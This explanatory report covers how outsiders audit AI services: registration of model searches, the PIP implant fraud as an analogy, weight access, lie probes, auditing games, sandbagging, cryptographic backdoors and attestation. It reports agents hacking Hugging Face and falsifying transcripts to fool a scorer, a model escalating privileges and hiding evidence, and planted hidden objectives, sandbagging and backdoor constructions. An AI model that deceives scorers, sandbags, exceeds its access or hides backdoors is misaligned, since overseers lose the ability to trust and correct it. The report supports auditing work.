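| The same, plus a search plan registered in advance | Caught | Caught |

The table is based on argument, since no auditors took part in the experiments. With the code and data, an auditor can retrain the original model and see that it differs from the edited one. But if the company searched through thousands of models and chose one, retraining produces exactly the model it disclosed, and the code and data don't reveal the models it rejected.

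Registration helps because the company commits to a plan before it knows which model will suit it. The plan covers the models the company will try, and the auditor later checks that the final model came from that plan. The plan should also fix the rule for choosing among those models, or a company that registers 2,500 candidates can still pick whichever one it prefers. Registration should come before any search, because a company that has already searched in private can register a plan that leads to the model it wants.

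Chou and colleagues examined 54 laws, guidance documents and standards, along with 11 court rulings. Every field they covered requires some documentation, and most allow a regulator or court to ask for code or training data, but none requires registration. They acknowledge that registration suits a single analysis, such as expert evidence in a trial, better than a service whose developers keep redesigning it. For services, they recommend keeping dated versions, so that a court judging a disputed decision can examine the model that made it. Their experiments used tabular data, and they note that language models may behave differently.

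### The breast implants that passed every audit

The disclosure table assumes that fear of penalties will keep companies from lying outright, though they may describe their work vaguely. But Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, lied to its certifier for years.

Under EU law, PIP chose and hired its own certifier, the German company TÜV Rheinland. The approved design used a medical silicone gel called NuSil. *The great French breast implant scandal* (Sage, Huet and Rosnoblet, 2012) draws on police interviews to describe how PIP departed from that design. PIP's founder told police that about three quarters of the implants contained the company's own unapproved gel, which cost a seventh as much as NuSil. TÜV announced its annual visits ten days ahead, and before each one workers removed the cheaper silicones and prepared a version of the documents that didn't mention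 them.

*Situation update on checking procedures performed by the health authorities* (2012), a report from the French health products agency Afssaps, lists TÜV's audits. Every audit from 1997 onwards ended in approval, including one in late January 2010. Seven weeks later, Afssaps sent its own inspectors because surgeons had reported early ruptures and the agency had received photographs of containers of unapproved material. It gave PIP five days' notice because it did not yet suspect fraud. According to Sage and colleagues, the inspectors noticed nothing abnormal on the first day. The next morning they went to the production site without telling PIP and found six discarded containers of industrial silicone along an outside wall. They also chose their own implant samples, sealed them and had them tested.

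Government inspections could fail. Afssaps visited the factory in 2001 and identified only the approved gel. In 2010 its inspectors had a tip and went somewhere PIP had not prepared.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that inspecting the delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) records that TÜV made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, announced all of them, and never inspected business records or had the implants examined. The court ruled that certifiers had no general duty to inspect records, examine devices or visit unannounced. They had to take all necessary steps only once they faced evidence that a device might not comply, so the law then required little of a certifier whose client hid the evidence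 well. The court left TÜV's liability to patients to national law.

Schmitt's point about invoices looks sound. An average implant took 330 cubic centimetres of gel, so 10,000 implants would need 3,300 litres. If three quarters of them contained something else, PIP would have needed to buy only about 825 litres of NuSil. PIP could have forged its own copies of the invoices, but not the supplier's. An inspector at the bank can do the same calculation. If the app gives a million answers a day and the developer bills the bank for 900,000 answers from version 4, something else produced the other 100,000.

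The EU later made unannounced audits mandatory. The Johner Institute, a consultancy on medical device rules, describes a 2013 recommendation that certifiers send at least two auditors unannounced, at unpredictable times, at least once every three years. A regulation adopted in 2017 requires random unannounced audits at least once every five years, and extends them to suppliers and subcontractors where appropriate. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed looser rules that would let certifiers replace on-site audits with remote ones, according to Arthur Cox's *MDR IVDR overview of the Commission’s December 2025 proposed amendments*. An auditor on a video call would probably have missed what was standing against PIP's outside wall. The certifiers' association objected to the cuts in surveillance, RAPS reported in *Notified body group raises safety concerns about targeted MDR/IVDR revision*.

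Unannounced inspections are less effective for software than for physical goods. The lead inspector estimated that PIP's six containers had held nearly nine tonnes of silicone, which is hard to hide once inspectors are at the gate, but an engineer can change a router's setting in seconds. An inspector of an AI service should therefore also ask for complete logs from past dates the company had no reason to prepare, such as an afternoon in July.

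### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then allowed three outside researchers to study what the agents had done. They were two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator, and one from Redwood Research, a research group that works on AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, set out the terms:

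- They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. The plan was for two, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data.
- They agreed on seven questions with OpenAI, which also chose the dates they covered. OpenAI's safeguards, its planned repairs and a later break-in to its own systems were out of scope.
- They could not query the main model involved. OpenAI said it had closed that model to its own researchers too.
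- They could not search OpenAI's systems directly and had to request data.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work.
- They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free API credits.

Even under these narrow terms, the investigators were able to question nine OpenAI researchers and obtain more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, along with about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' unedited reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had shared a message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying to learn how their test was scored more than to steal the answers. Outsiders could not have learned this by questioning a public model.

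The researchers also checked whether OpenAI had given them everything relevant. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of an intrusion. It later supplied 1,196, including some duplicates, using the simpler rule of selecting agents that had used the message board. The researchers then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This is a good way to detect selective disclosure, though OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts.

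In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. They were developing ways to fool an automated scorer that they wrongly believed would read the transcripts. The researchers found only small, obvious test fakes, but they could not rule out subtler ones. They had too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. They acknowledge that they might not have noticed if it had misled them.

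The researchers, who worked by invitation, also acknowledge that they did not want to discourage other companies from letting investigators in. They write that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions. An inspector with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about future invitations.

### Secrecy, privacy and cost

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes how auditors ask for more access to models and companies resist, citing trade secrets and privacy. Companies have the same concerns about their code and logs.

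Trade secrets are a better reason to limit what an inspector publishes than what she reads. OpenAI let Wijk and colleagues read the agents' raw reasoning but allowed only thirty excerpts in the public report; their private report to the company had more than a hundred. Readers can't check the reasoning behind a conclusion, however, if the company has removed the evidence. Wijk and colleagues therefore stated on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. Every inspection report could include such a statement.

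Privacy is a stronger objection, since bank customers haven't agreed to let a stranger read about their missed payments. But the inspector can check most of the path without reading any conversations. She needs the model's name, the version of the prompt and a hash of the answer at each stage. If the hash of the model's output matches the hash of the text on the screen, the app didn't change the answer. She would only have to read a sample of the answers that didn't match, with names and account details removed.

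The medical device industry gives some idea of the cost. MedTech Europe (2026), which represents manufacturers, puts the rise in spending on keeping and renewing certificates at 50% or more over five years, compared with the previous rules, and at 70% or more for makers of diagnostic tests. The group has an interest in a high figure, and the spending covers much more than surprise visits. Team-NB's *Proposal for risk adaptive surveillance system* (2026), from the certifiers' association, would save money by inspecting reliable companies less. Every manufacturer would start under close surveillance, then move to a medium level after three years without trouble and to a reduced level after six. A serious incident or a credible tip could return it to close surveillance at once.

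An AI regulator could copy this. But PIP had a clean audit record for more than a decade, so the regulator should treat clean audits as a reason for fewer visits only if those audits could have detected fraud.

### False records and daily changes

The hardest objection to answer is that a company can tailor its records to satisfy the inspector. Sage and colleagues quote French officials who doubted that even an unannounced inspection would have exposed PIP. The best defence is to compare the company's records with ones it doesn't control, such as a supplier's invoices.

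The inspector can also make her own records. Months before the visit, she opens ordinary accounts with the bank, asks questions and saves what appears on the screen, with the time. When she arrives, she asks for the log entries for those times. The bank doesn't know in advance which requests were hers, so to go undetected, a false log would have to match what every customer saw. Comparing the records would expose a log falsified to hide the trimming of answers, but not a false model name, because customers never see which model answered. To check the model name, she would need a record that neither the bank nor the developer could rewrite.

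If a service changes every day, the inspector's findings may be out of date by the next morning. Dated versions and complete logs let her go back to any day, and the regulator can keep drawing 300 log entries a day after she has left. Each change would show up quickly, though somebody would still have to decide whether it mattered. For example, the inspector could learn from accurate records that the bank had replaced its system prompt on 3 June, but she would have to question the chatbot again to find out whether the new prompt had made the advice worse.

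## Access to the model's weights

The bank's logs record the chatbot's answers to customers last July, but they don't show how it would answer a question nobody has asked. An auditor who can only send questions has to think of one that exposes a problem. If she has the model's weights, she can look for problems in other ways.

An auditor with access to the model's weights can read its internal activity. As the model processes a question, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next. The auditor can train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise patterns in these numbers, such as one that tends to accompany a lie.

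She can also search systematically for failures. The weights let her calculate a gradient, which shows how a small change to each part of the input would affect the chance of a harmful answer. She makes the most promising change, recalculates and repeats. Words can't be changed by small amounts, so she uses the gradient to pick likely replacement words and then tries them.

Finally, she can retrain the model. Developers often train a model to refuse dangerous requests without removing the knowledge needed to answer them, and further training on a few examples can undo the refusals. By retraining the model, the auditor can see what a thief who copied the weights could get from it.

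### The case for access in 2024

When Casper and colleagues argued for access to model weights in early 2024, outside auditors of the leading models could usually do little more than query them. Google had told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than reading its source code, and gave auditing its inputs and outputs as an example.

Casper and colleagues replied that an auditor with the weights can do everything an auditor limited to queries can do, and more. Attackers were already benefiting from gradients. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on open models and then trying them on the closed ones.

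They also argued that querying a model can reveal a failure but cannot show that none exists, whereas studying its internals can provide some evidence that none does. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot panders to users' politics. If none of the classifiers she tries can tell from the model's activations whether a user has claimed to be conservative or liberal, the chatbot is probably not adapting its answers to that claim. The strength of this evidence depends on the quality of her classifiers, since a better one might succeed.

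Access to the weights can't, in principle, leave an auditor worse off, because she can ignore them. But that doesn't establish how much the access helps, or whether she would learn more by using the same effort to ask extra questions.

### Access compared with more questions

Goyal and colleagues measured this trade-off in November 2026. They trained probes for three auditing tasks and varied the level of access, the number of queries and the size of the probe. The lowest level of access was the model's answer alone. Higher levels added the model's scores or probabilities, and then its layers one at a time, starting with the one nearest the output.

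One task was to estimate the gap between two groups' average results, using 1,650 small classifiers. With all but the smallest probes, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the outputs already contain what the auditor needs to estimate the gap. An auditor of a hiring tool should therefore ask for more applicants' results before asking for the weights.

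The other two tasks were to detect manipulated answers and lies. Goyal and colleagues scored both tasks by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For lies, AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

In the manipulation task, a developer received one input but reported the model's response to another. For example, when asked about a rejected applicant, a lender might report its decision on a similar applicant it had approved. With access only to decisions, the probe had an AUROC of about 0.50, regardless of its size or the number of queries. Any single yes or no could be genuine, so the decisions gave no sign of the substitution. Access to the model's raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer by 0.06 and the first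 hidden layer by 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. The first layer is closest to the input, so it probably retains more traces of which application the model processed.

These gains bring the average AUROC to only about 0.69, on small classifiers with five input features. The experiment also assumes that the developer lies about the input but supplies the genuine activations for the input it actually used. A more thorough developer could forge those too, though that would be harder than changing a yes to a no. An auditor who holds the weights doesn't need the probe, because she can run the application through the model herself and compare the decisions. The result is therefore most relevant to partial access, where the developer does the calculations and sends her the numbers.

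To study lies, Goyal and colleagues used four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models judged whether statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive. The researchers counted a wrong answer as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and otherwise judged the statement correctly.

| AUROC for detecting lies | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
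| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

A probe with access to one layer and 100 transcripts did slightly better than one with 3,000 transcripts and no layers. Each further layer added 0.01 or less to the AUROC on average, so an auditor with this aim could ask for much less than the full weights. The benefit varied between models, and the AUROC from the reply text alone was 0.91 for Gemma but 0.78 for Mistral.

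The probes did much worse on kinds of lie that were missing from their training. With full access and the most data, their average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one new kind, a model chose a different answer than usual when a user seemed to intend harm. On these lies the probes scored 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than guessing. Training on more transcripts of the original kind usually made the probes slightly worse on new kinds, perhaps because they were learning to recognise the instruction to lie.

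Even a detector that scores 0.98 can raise mostly false alarms when lies are rare. It might catch 90% of lies and wrongly flag 5% of honest answers. If one answer in 1,000 is a lie, more than 98% of the answers it flags will be honest.

### Looking for a hidden objective

A probe for lies helps an auditor who already suspects lying. Finding a flaw is harder when she doesn't know what to look for. Researchers study this problem with auditing games, in which one team gives a model a secret flaw and others try to find it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a game played on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that put chocolate in every recipe, asked for tips and broke coding conventions. The auditor had to find the single motivation behind dozens of such habits.

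In the best-known auditing game, held in 2025, researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the objective. Goyal and colleagues point out that the team restricted to an API failed, while the teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded.

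This result supports giving auditors deeper access, but only one team worked without it, and the training data may have mattered as much as the weights. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* later tested AI agents on the same game and found that tools for reading the model's internals and a tool for searching its training data were both key to winning.

In a larger comparison, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They also trained the models not to confess. An investigating agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. Each run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

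| Tool added to ordinary chat | Needs internal access? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes passages for the target to continue | No | 58.0% |
| A helper model gets the target to write the user's messages | No | 53.2% |
| A helper model chooses the first words of the target's answers | No | 51.6% |
| Altering activations to encourage honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

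The honesty tool hurt the agent's performance because models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent pursued these false leads. Other internal tools sometimes helped. Using chat alone, the agent found one model's scepticism about AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs. A tool that splits activations into recognisable concepts raised this to 8, but two of the helper-model tools raised it to 15.

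Internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost four points on models trained more strongly not to confess. The agent often had the right clue but drew the wrong conclusion, so a more capable investigator might benefit more from the same access. The three most successful tools also require control over the raw text the model receives, which customers of a chat website don't have.

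*Pando* (2026) helps explain why the results vary. Asking a model about its behaviour worked at least as well as every internal method when the model's explanations were faithful. When the explanations were missing or misleading, some internal methods helped, but most still failed. The weights are therefore most useful when the auditor can't rely on the model's explanations. But all these games use flaws that researchers planted, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that success with planted flaws may not carry over to behaviour that arises naturally.

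### Turning activations into words

Developers now use natural language autoencoders, a newer method, in audits before release. One model describes an activation in words, and another tries to reconstruct it from that description. Training rewards the pair for close reconstructions, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) gives two examples. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, the method revealed cases in which the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's answer mentioned one. In the other example, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to give itself extra privileges on a computer and then removed the evidence. The method's descriptions presented the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. An auditor who saw only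 the actions would have had to guess why the model removed the evidence.

The descriptions also contain false claims, and generating a description for every token of a long transcript takes too much computation. Bazzani and Mossing made the descriptions more accurate by rewarding claims that a grader could verify. But neither this nor their other changes made the method better at detecting whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. This gap is serious because auditors often want to know whether changing one detail would have changed the model's behavior.

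### Drawing out hidden abilities

A model might sandbag, which means deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous abilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which one team at the UK's AISI prepared five models. Two hid their abilities unless the prompt contained a password, and three were honest but had distracting habits, such as using double negatives.

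Auditors examined five models, two of which were hiding something. When they could question the models and read their activations but not retrain them, they classified one correctly after up to 160 hours of work. They missed one of the two models that were hiding something and wrongly accused all three honest ones. When they could also retrain the models, they classified two correctly, fewer than the three they would have got right by calling every model honest.

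Retraining was much better at drawing out abilities than at identifying which models were sandbagging. Training on one correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. But it sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. An auditor who needs to know how dangerous a model could be doesn't have to settle that question, because she can retrain every model and report the higher of its scores before and after.

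That score is still only a minimum, because another method might draw out more. Models with a password may also be easier to unlock than models that sandbag on their own. The training examples had to come from the right test, so an auditor who doesn't think to test for an ability won't uncover it this way.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) partly addresses this problem by retraining a small part of the model on a fixed set of examples. In controlled tests, this brought out hidden behaviours even though the auditor didn't know what triggered them and the examples didn't closely match them. Nobody has yet compared this method properly with other auditing methods.

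### Behaviour that survives inspection

Some planted behaviour may be impossible to find in practice, even with the weights. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that buys a loan model from a dishonest supplier. The supplier wants to sell approvals to applicants the model would reject, so it adds a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that responds to a secret signal.

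One way to build it is with digital signatures. The supplier keeps a secret key for making signatures and adds a component to the model that checks them. This component treats most of the application as the message, and a few insignificant digits, such as the pence in the loan amount, as its signature. The model approves the loan if the signature is valid and otherwise decides as usual.

A backdoor based on digital signatures can be added to any model. If secure signatures exist, an auditor without the secret key cannot efficiently find even one input on which the altered and original models differ. This holds even if she has the weights, though she may then be able to see that the model contains a signature checker. The proof that the backdoor's existence is undetectable covers only auditors who are limited to queries.

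The form that survives inspection of the weights applies to a much simpler kind of network, with one hidden layer. It decides according to the sign of:

Σ w<sub>i</sub> cos(2π(g<sub>i</sub> · x + b<sub>i</sub>))

Here x is the application, the g<sub>i</sub> and b<sub>i</sub> are random numbers, and training sets only the w<sub>i</sub>. The supplier chooses a secret vector s and draws each g<sub>i</sub> so that g<sub>i</sub> · s is close to a whole number plus a half. Adding s to an application shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses its sign and therefore the decision. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient method can distinguish these g<sub>i</sub> from honest random numbers if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points) are as hard as cryptographers believe. They give a similar construction for another one-hidden-layer network, based on the assumed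 difficulty of a statistical problem called sparse PCA.

The supplier can use the agreed data and training method and tamper only with the random numbers. An auditor who reads the code, the data and every weight would still not detect the tampering.

Language models are very different from these networks, because training changes all their layers. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the result to deeper networks, but the first layer still has to be random and fixed, and the other layers must not magnify or shrink differences too much. The backdoor is also narrower: for any input, its owner can find a different one for which the network gives almost the same output. But the guarantee is stronger, because even unlimited computing power would barely help an auditor tell an altered network from an unaltered one.

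*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the backdoor result to language models, but only if honest developers also obfuscate their models, which means scrambling a program so that nobody can work out how it operates. Bogdanov and colleagues consider this far from practical.

Some results favour the auditor. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. If the model can learn the secret trigger from those labels, an auditor with the weights and as many labelled examples can learn it too. But an auditor rarely has examples of a trigger she hasn't found, and the result doesn't cover a dishonest developer, who can set the weights directly. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*,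 show that it is sometimes possible to remove a backdoor without detecting it or seeing the weights.

Nobody has proved that an ordinary language model can carry a backdoor this strong, but no known method can rule one out. After studying the weights, an auditor can report which methods she used and that they found no hidden behaviour, but she can't certify that there is none. A backdoor doesn't affect a failure rate measured on customers' real questions, as long as those customers don't use the trigger.

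### The system around the weights

An auditor who fully understood the weights would still know nothing about the software around them. She could study the model under any system prompt, but she would need information about the bank's configuration to know which prompt its customers get.

Her findings also apply only to the file she examined. The bank's customers may be getting answers from another version of the model, or from a compressed copy of that file.

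### Protecting the weights during an audit

Companies have a good reason to guard their weights. Anyone who copies the file has the product and can retrain it to remove its safeguards, so a leak could harm the public as well as the company. But an auditor can work with the weights without taking a copy. Casper and colleagues suggest several arrangements:

- The auditor sends programs through a remote interface, and the company runs them on the model and returns the results.
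- She develops her tests on a mock model, which she can examine freely, before the company runs them on the real one.
- She works in a secure room at the company's offices.
- She signs a confidentiality agreement with penalties, as financial auditors do.

Remote access is convenient but creates risks for both the company and the auditor. An auditor might be able to reconstruct the weights from enough of the results, so the company should be able to object to particular requests, and a third party should settle the dispute. The company could also run the auditor's programs on a different model. Working in a secure room makes it easier to check which file she is studying. There is precedent for on-site work with sensitive material, since the International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities. Casper and colleagues add that a company's own employees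 may be a greater risk than auditors, because competitors regularly recruit them.

In September 2026, leading developers committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests AI models, hopes to do this work itself, but its point about timing is sound.

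On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo and METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

The dispute has also moved from what evaluators may see to what they may publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over publication because findings could reveal trade secrets. That risk could justify removing details of how a model works, but not the auditor's conclusion or a description of her access. Without that description, readers can't tell how much confidence a clean result deserves, because "white-box access" could mean receiving one layer's activations from the company or spending a month in a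 secure room with permission to retrain the model.

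## Compute attestation

Neither access to the weights nor statistical tests of the answers can prove that the bank's customers are getting version 4. With compute attestation, the machine that answers the customer also produces evidence of which program and weights it ran.

### Hashes, signatures and measurements

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If an auditor publishes the hash of the weights she tested, anyone with a file of weights can check whether it matches. But the bank's customers have no copy of the weights it runs, and the bank could show them the published hash whatever it was running.

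The hash therefore has to come from something the bank doesn't control. A trusted execution environment, often called an enclave, is a hardware-isolated area whose contents the machine's operator cannot read or alter. When the enclave starts, the hardware hashes the software inside it. The chip signs this hash, called the measurement, with a secret key that never leaves the chip, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

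Remote attestation means checking such a record from a distance. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, lists three checks:

1. The signature traces back to the chip maker's certificates, so the chip is genuine.
2. The measurement matches the hash of software that the checker has approved.
3. The record contains a random number that the checker has just sent, so it isn't a copy of an old record.

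The random number stops the bank from running the approved software on Monday and sending Monday's record again on Tuesday. The comparison with approved software is only as reliable as the approval, which requires somebody to read the software, build it and confirm that it gives the expected measurement.

The measurement covers what is in the enclave when it starts. A model's weights are often loaded later because the files are large. The approved software then has to hash them itself and put the result in a record for the chip to sign.

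### An audit inside an enclave

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use these parts to link an audit to the answers that customers receive later:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test questions and on the program that asks and marks them.
2. An enclave starts from public software, creates a new pair of encryption keys and publishes an attestation of the public one. Only the enclave can read what others encrypt with that key.
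3. The developer checks the attestation, then encrypts the model and sends it in. The auditor does the same with the questions and the marking program. Neither sees what the other sent.
4. The enclave runs the audit in a sandbox, a closed-off area that stops the model and the marking program from interfering with anything else. The audit produces one overall result.
5. The enclave hashes the model and the audit files, signs a record that links them to the result, publishes it in a public log and shuts down.
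6. To serve customers, a new enclave fetches that record and loads the developer's model. If the model's hash differs from the one in the record, the enclave shuts down.
7. A customer encrypts her question and sends it in. She gets back the answer and a signed record that ties together the model, the audit result, her question and the answer.

The developer never sees the questions, so it can't prepare answers to them. It also can't swap in another model after the audit. A customer who gets a harmful answer can prove to a regulator that the audited model wrote it. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use the same kind of proof in court after an accident.

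In the paper's text, the signature in step 5 covers the result, but the pseudocode signs only the two hashes and publishes the result separately. An implementation should include the result in the signed record, because otherwise somebody could replace it.

The design also allows the developer to audit a compressed copy of the model and serve the original. An enclave makes the copy and signs a record that proves which model it came from, but not that the two behave alike. In the prototype, the compressed model answered 51.4% of general knowledge questions correctly and the uncompressed one 58.9%, though the two runs also differed in other settings. A cautious auditor would limit her certificate to the copy she tested.

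### What isolation costs

The prototype ran a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on ordinary processors in Amazon's enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues sent it 500 prompts from each of three standard tests and repeated the tests without an enclave.

| Set-up | Tokens a second | Price per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| No enclave, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 |
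| Graphics chip (GPU), no enclave | 202 | $0.12 |

The paper says the prototype costs 21.7 times as much as a GPU, which understates the gap. That figure, $2.61 divided by $0.12, compares an ordinary processor with a GPU, both without an enclave. Adding the enclave roughly doubles the processor's price, mainly because it requires a larger machine for the same number of working cores. The enclave therefore costs about 48 times as much as the GPU.

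That cost is manageable for an audit. If the bank's auditor needs 3,000 answers of 250 tokens each, the enclave would take almost five days and cost about $44, while the GPU would take an hour and cost 90 cents. But serving a million such answers a day would cost about $14,500 daily in enclaves, compared with $300 on GPUs.

Newer GPUs can run in a protected mode. The processor's enclave and the GPU each produce a signed report, and the GPU releases the session keys only after the signatures are verified. The hardware encrypts data passing between the two. Schnabl and colleagues expected this might bring the cost down to five times that of ordinary GPU use, but later measurements are far lower. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek and Copik (2025) found that protection reduced the throughput of Nvidia's H100 by 4% to 8%, and by less when the chip handled more requests at once or longer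 ones.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested Nvidia's newer B200 chips in June 2026, running the same machine with protection on and off. With protection on, a model with 229 billion parameters ran about 1.5% slower on four chips and 3% slower on eight. A 3% slowdown would raise the bank's cost from $300 to $309 a day. Training slowed more, by 10% to 13%, because the chips exchange so much encrypted data.

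Poor configuration can raise the performance penalty for answering questions to 30–40%. With protection on, the GPU calculates just as fast, but each instruction sent to it takes about 12 microseconds longer. In a simplified test, software that sent 181 instructions one at a time for each step ran 2.4 times slower. Bundling the instructions reduced the slowdown to 4%.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor with an interest in low figures, and they did not measure how long attestation itself takes. They also assumed that the protection works and measured only its overhead. Still, *Confidential LLM Inference*, from ETH Zurich, supports their findings. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) also found a fairly stable loss of speed on one H100, though the larger of its two models reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests. Overhead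 is no longer a good reason for a large provider to refuse attestation.

### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A provider can also prove mathematically that a particular model produced an answer, without relying on special hardware. The proof works because a calculation can be checked without repeating it. As a simple example, suppose the provider claims that multiplying two large grids of numbers, A and B, gives C. The checker picks a random list of numbers r and compares A(Br) with Cr. If C is wrong anywhere, the two will almost certainly differ. For grids with 1,000 rows and columns, the check takes about three million multiplications of individual numbers, while the full calculation takes about a billion.

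Proofs for language models apply related ideas to every layer. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, which works like a hash, and then attaches a proof to each answer. In a zero-knowledge proof, the checker learns nothing about the weights except that they match the commitment.

According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), producing such proofs used to take many orders of magnitude more computation than producing the answers. The gap has shrunk quickly. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic introduced a prototype called FlashProve in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that one GPU produced proofs at about 110 tokens a second. The only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours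 for 1,000 tokens. The proofs still take 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as the answers. Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor.

Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and then covers roughly 16 million requests, which would last the bank 16 days. Anthropic also published computer-checked proofs that the protocol is sound. But the company doesn't promise that the technical paper, the checked protocol and the running code all match, so somebody has to compare them by hand.

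FlashProve also proves less than its purpose suggests. By default, a proof covers only the most likely token after a passage of text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check the random choice between likely tokens, and it accepts a shortened reply as complete. These details come from *Sable* (2026) by Solberg, who built a rival system.

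Sable covers every token, where the reply ends, and the random choices, which follow from a number that the customer helps to set. Proving a sequence of 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion parameters took 92.5 seconds, 41 to 50 times as long as the computation itself, and cost about 6.4 cents. But the proofs leak information, and about 20,000 of them would reveal the weights, so Sable suits only models whose weights are already public.

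Both systems prove that an output came from an integer version of the model. Ordinary decimal arithmetic can give slightly different results on different hardware, which rules out an exact proof. Solberg's integer version assigned the highest probability to the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. An auditor who relies on these proofs therefore has to test the integer version, and the provider has to serve it.

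Proving all the bank's answers would cost about $64,000 a day if each request used 4,096 tokens, including the system prompt and any retrieved documents. A regulator could instead pick 300 answers at random after customers have received them and demand proofs of only those, which would cost about $19. If all 300 pass, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of answers came from another model. The bank must commit to its answers before it knows which ones she will pick.

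### Recomputing a sample

Another way to check an answer is to rerun part of the calculation. In TOPLOC, a method Solberg describes, the provider records a compact fingerprint of the model's internal activity. Anyone with the weights can then repeat the calculation and check whether the activity matches the fingerprint closely enough. This works for open models, but the developer of a closed model would have to share its weights with the checker.

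Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, avoid this by running the recomputation in an enclave at the provider. Their system, AFTune, divides the model into blocks of layers. While the model answers a question, the provider records the numbers passing between blocks and sends the customer hashes of them. The customer later picks a block, and the enclave recomputes only that block, so it doesn't need enough memory for the whole model.

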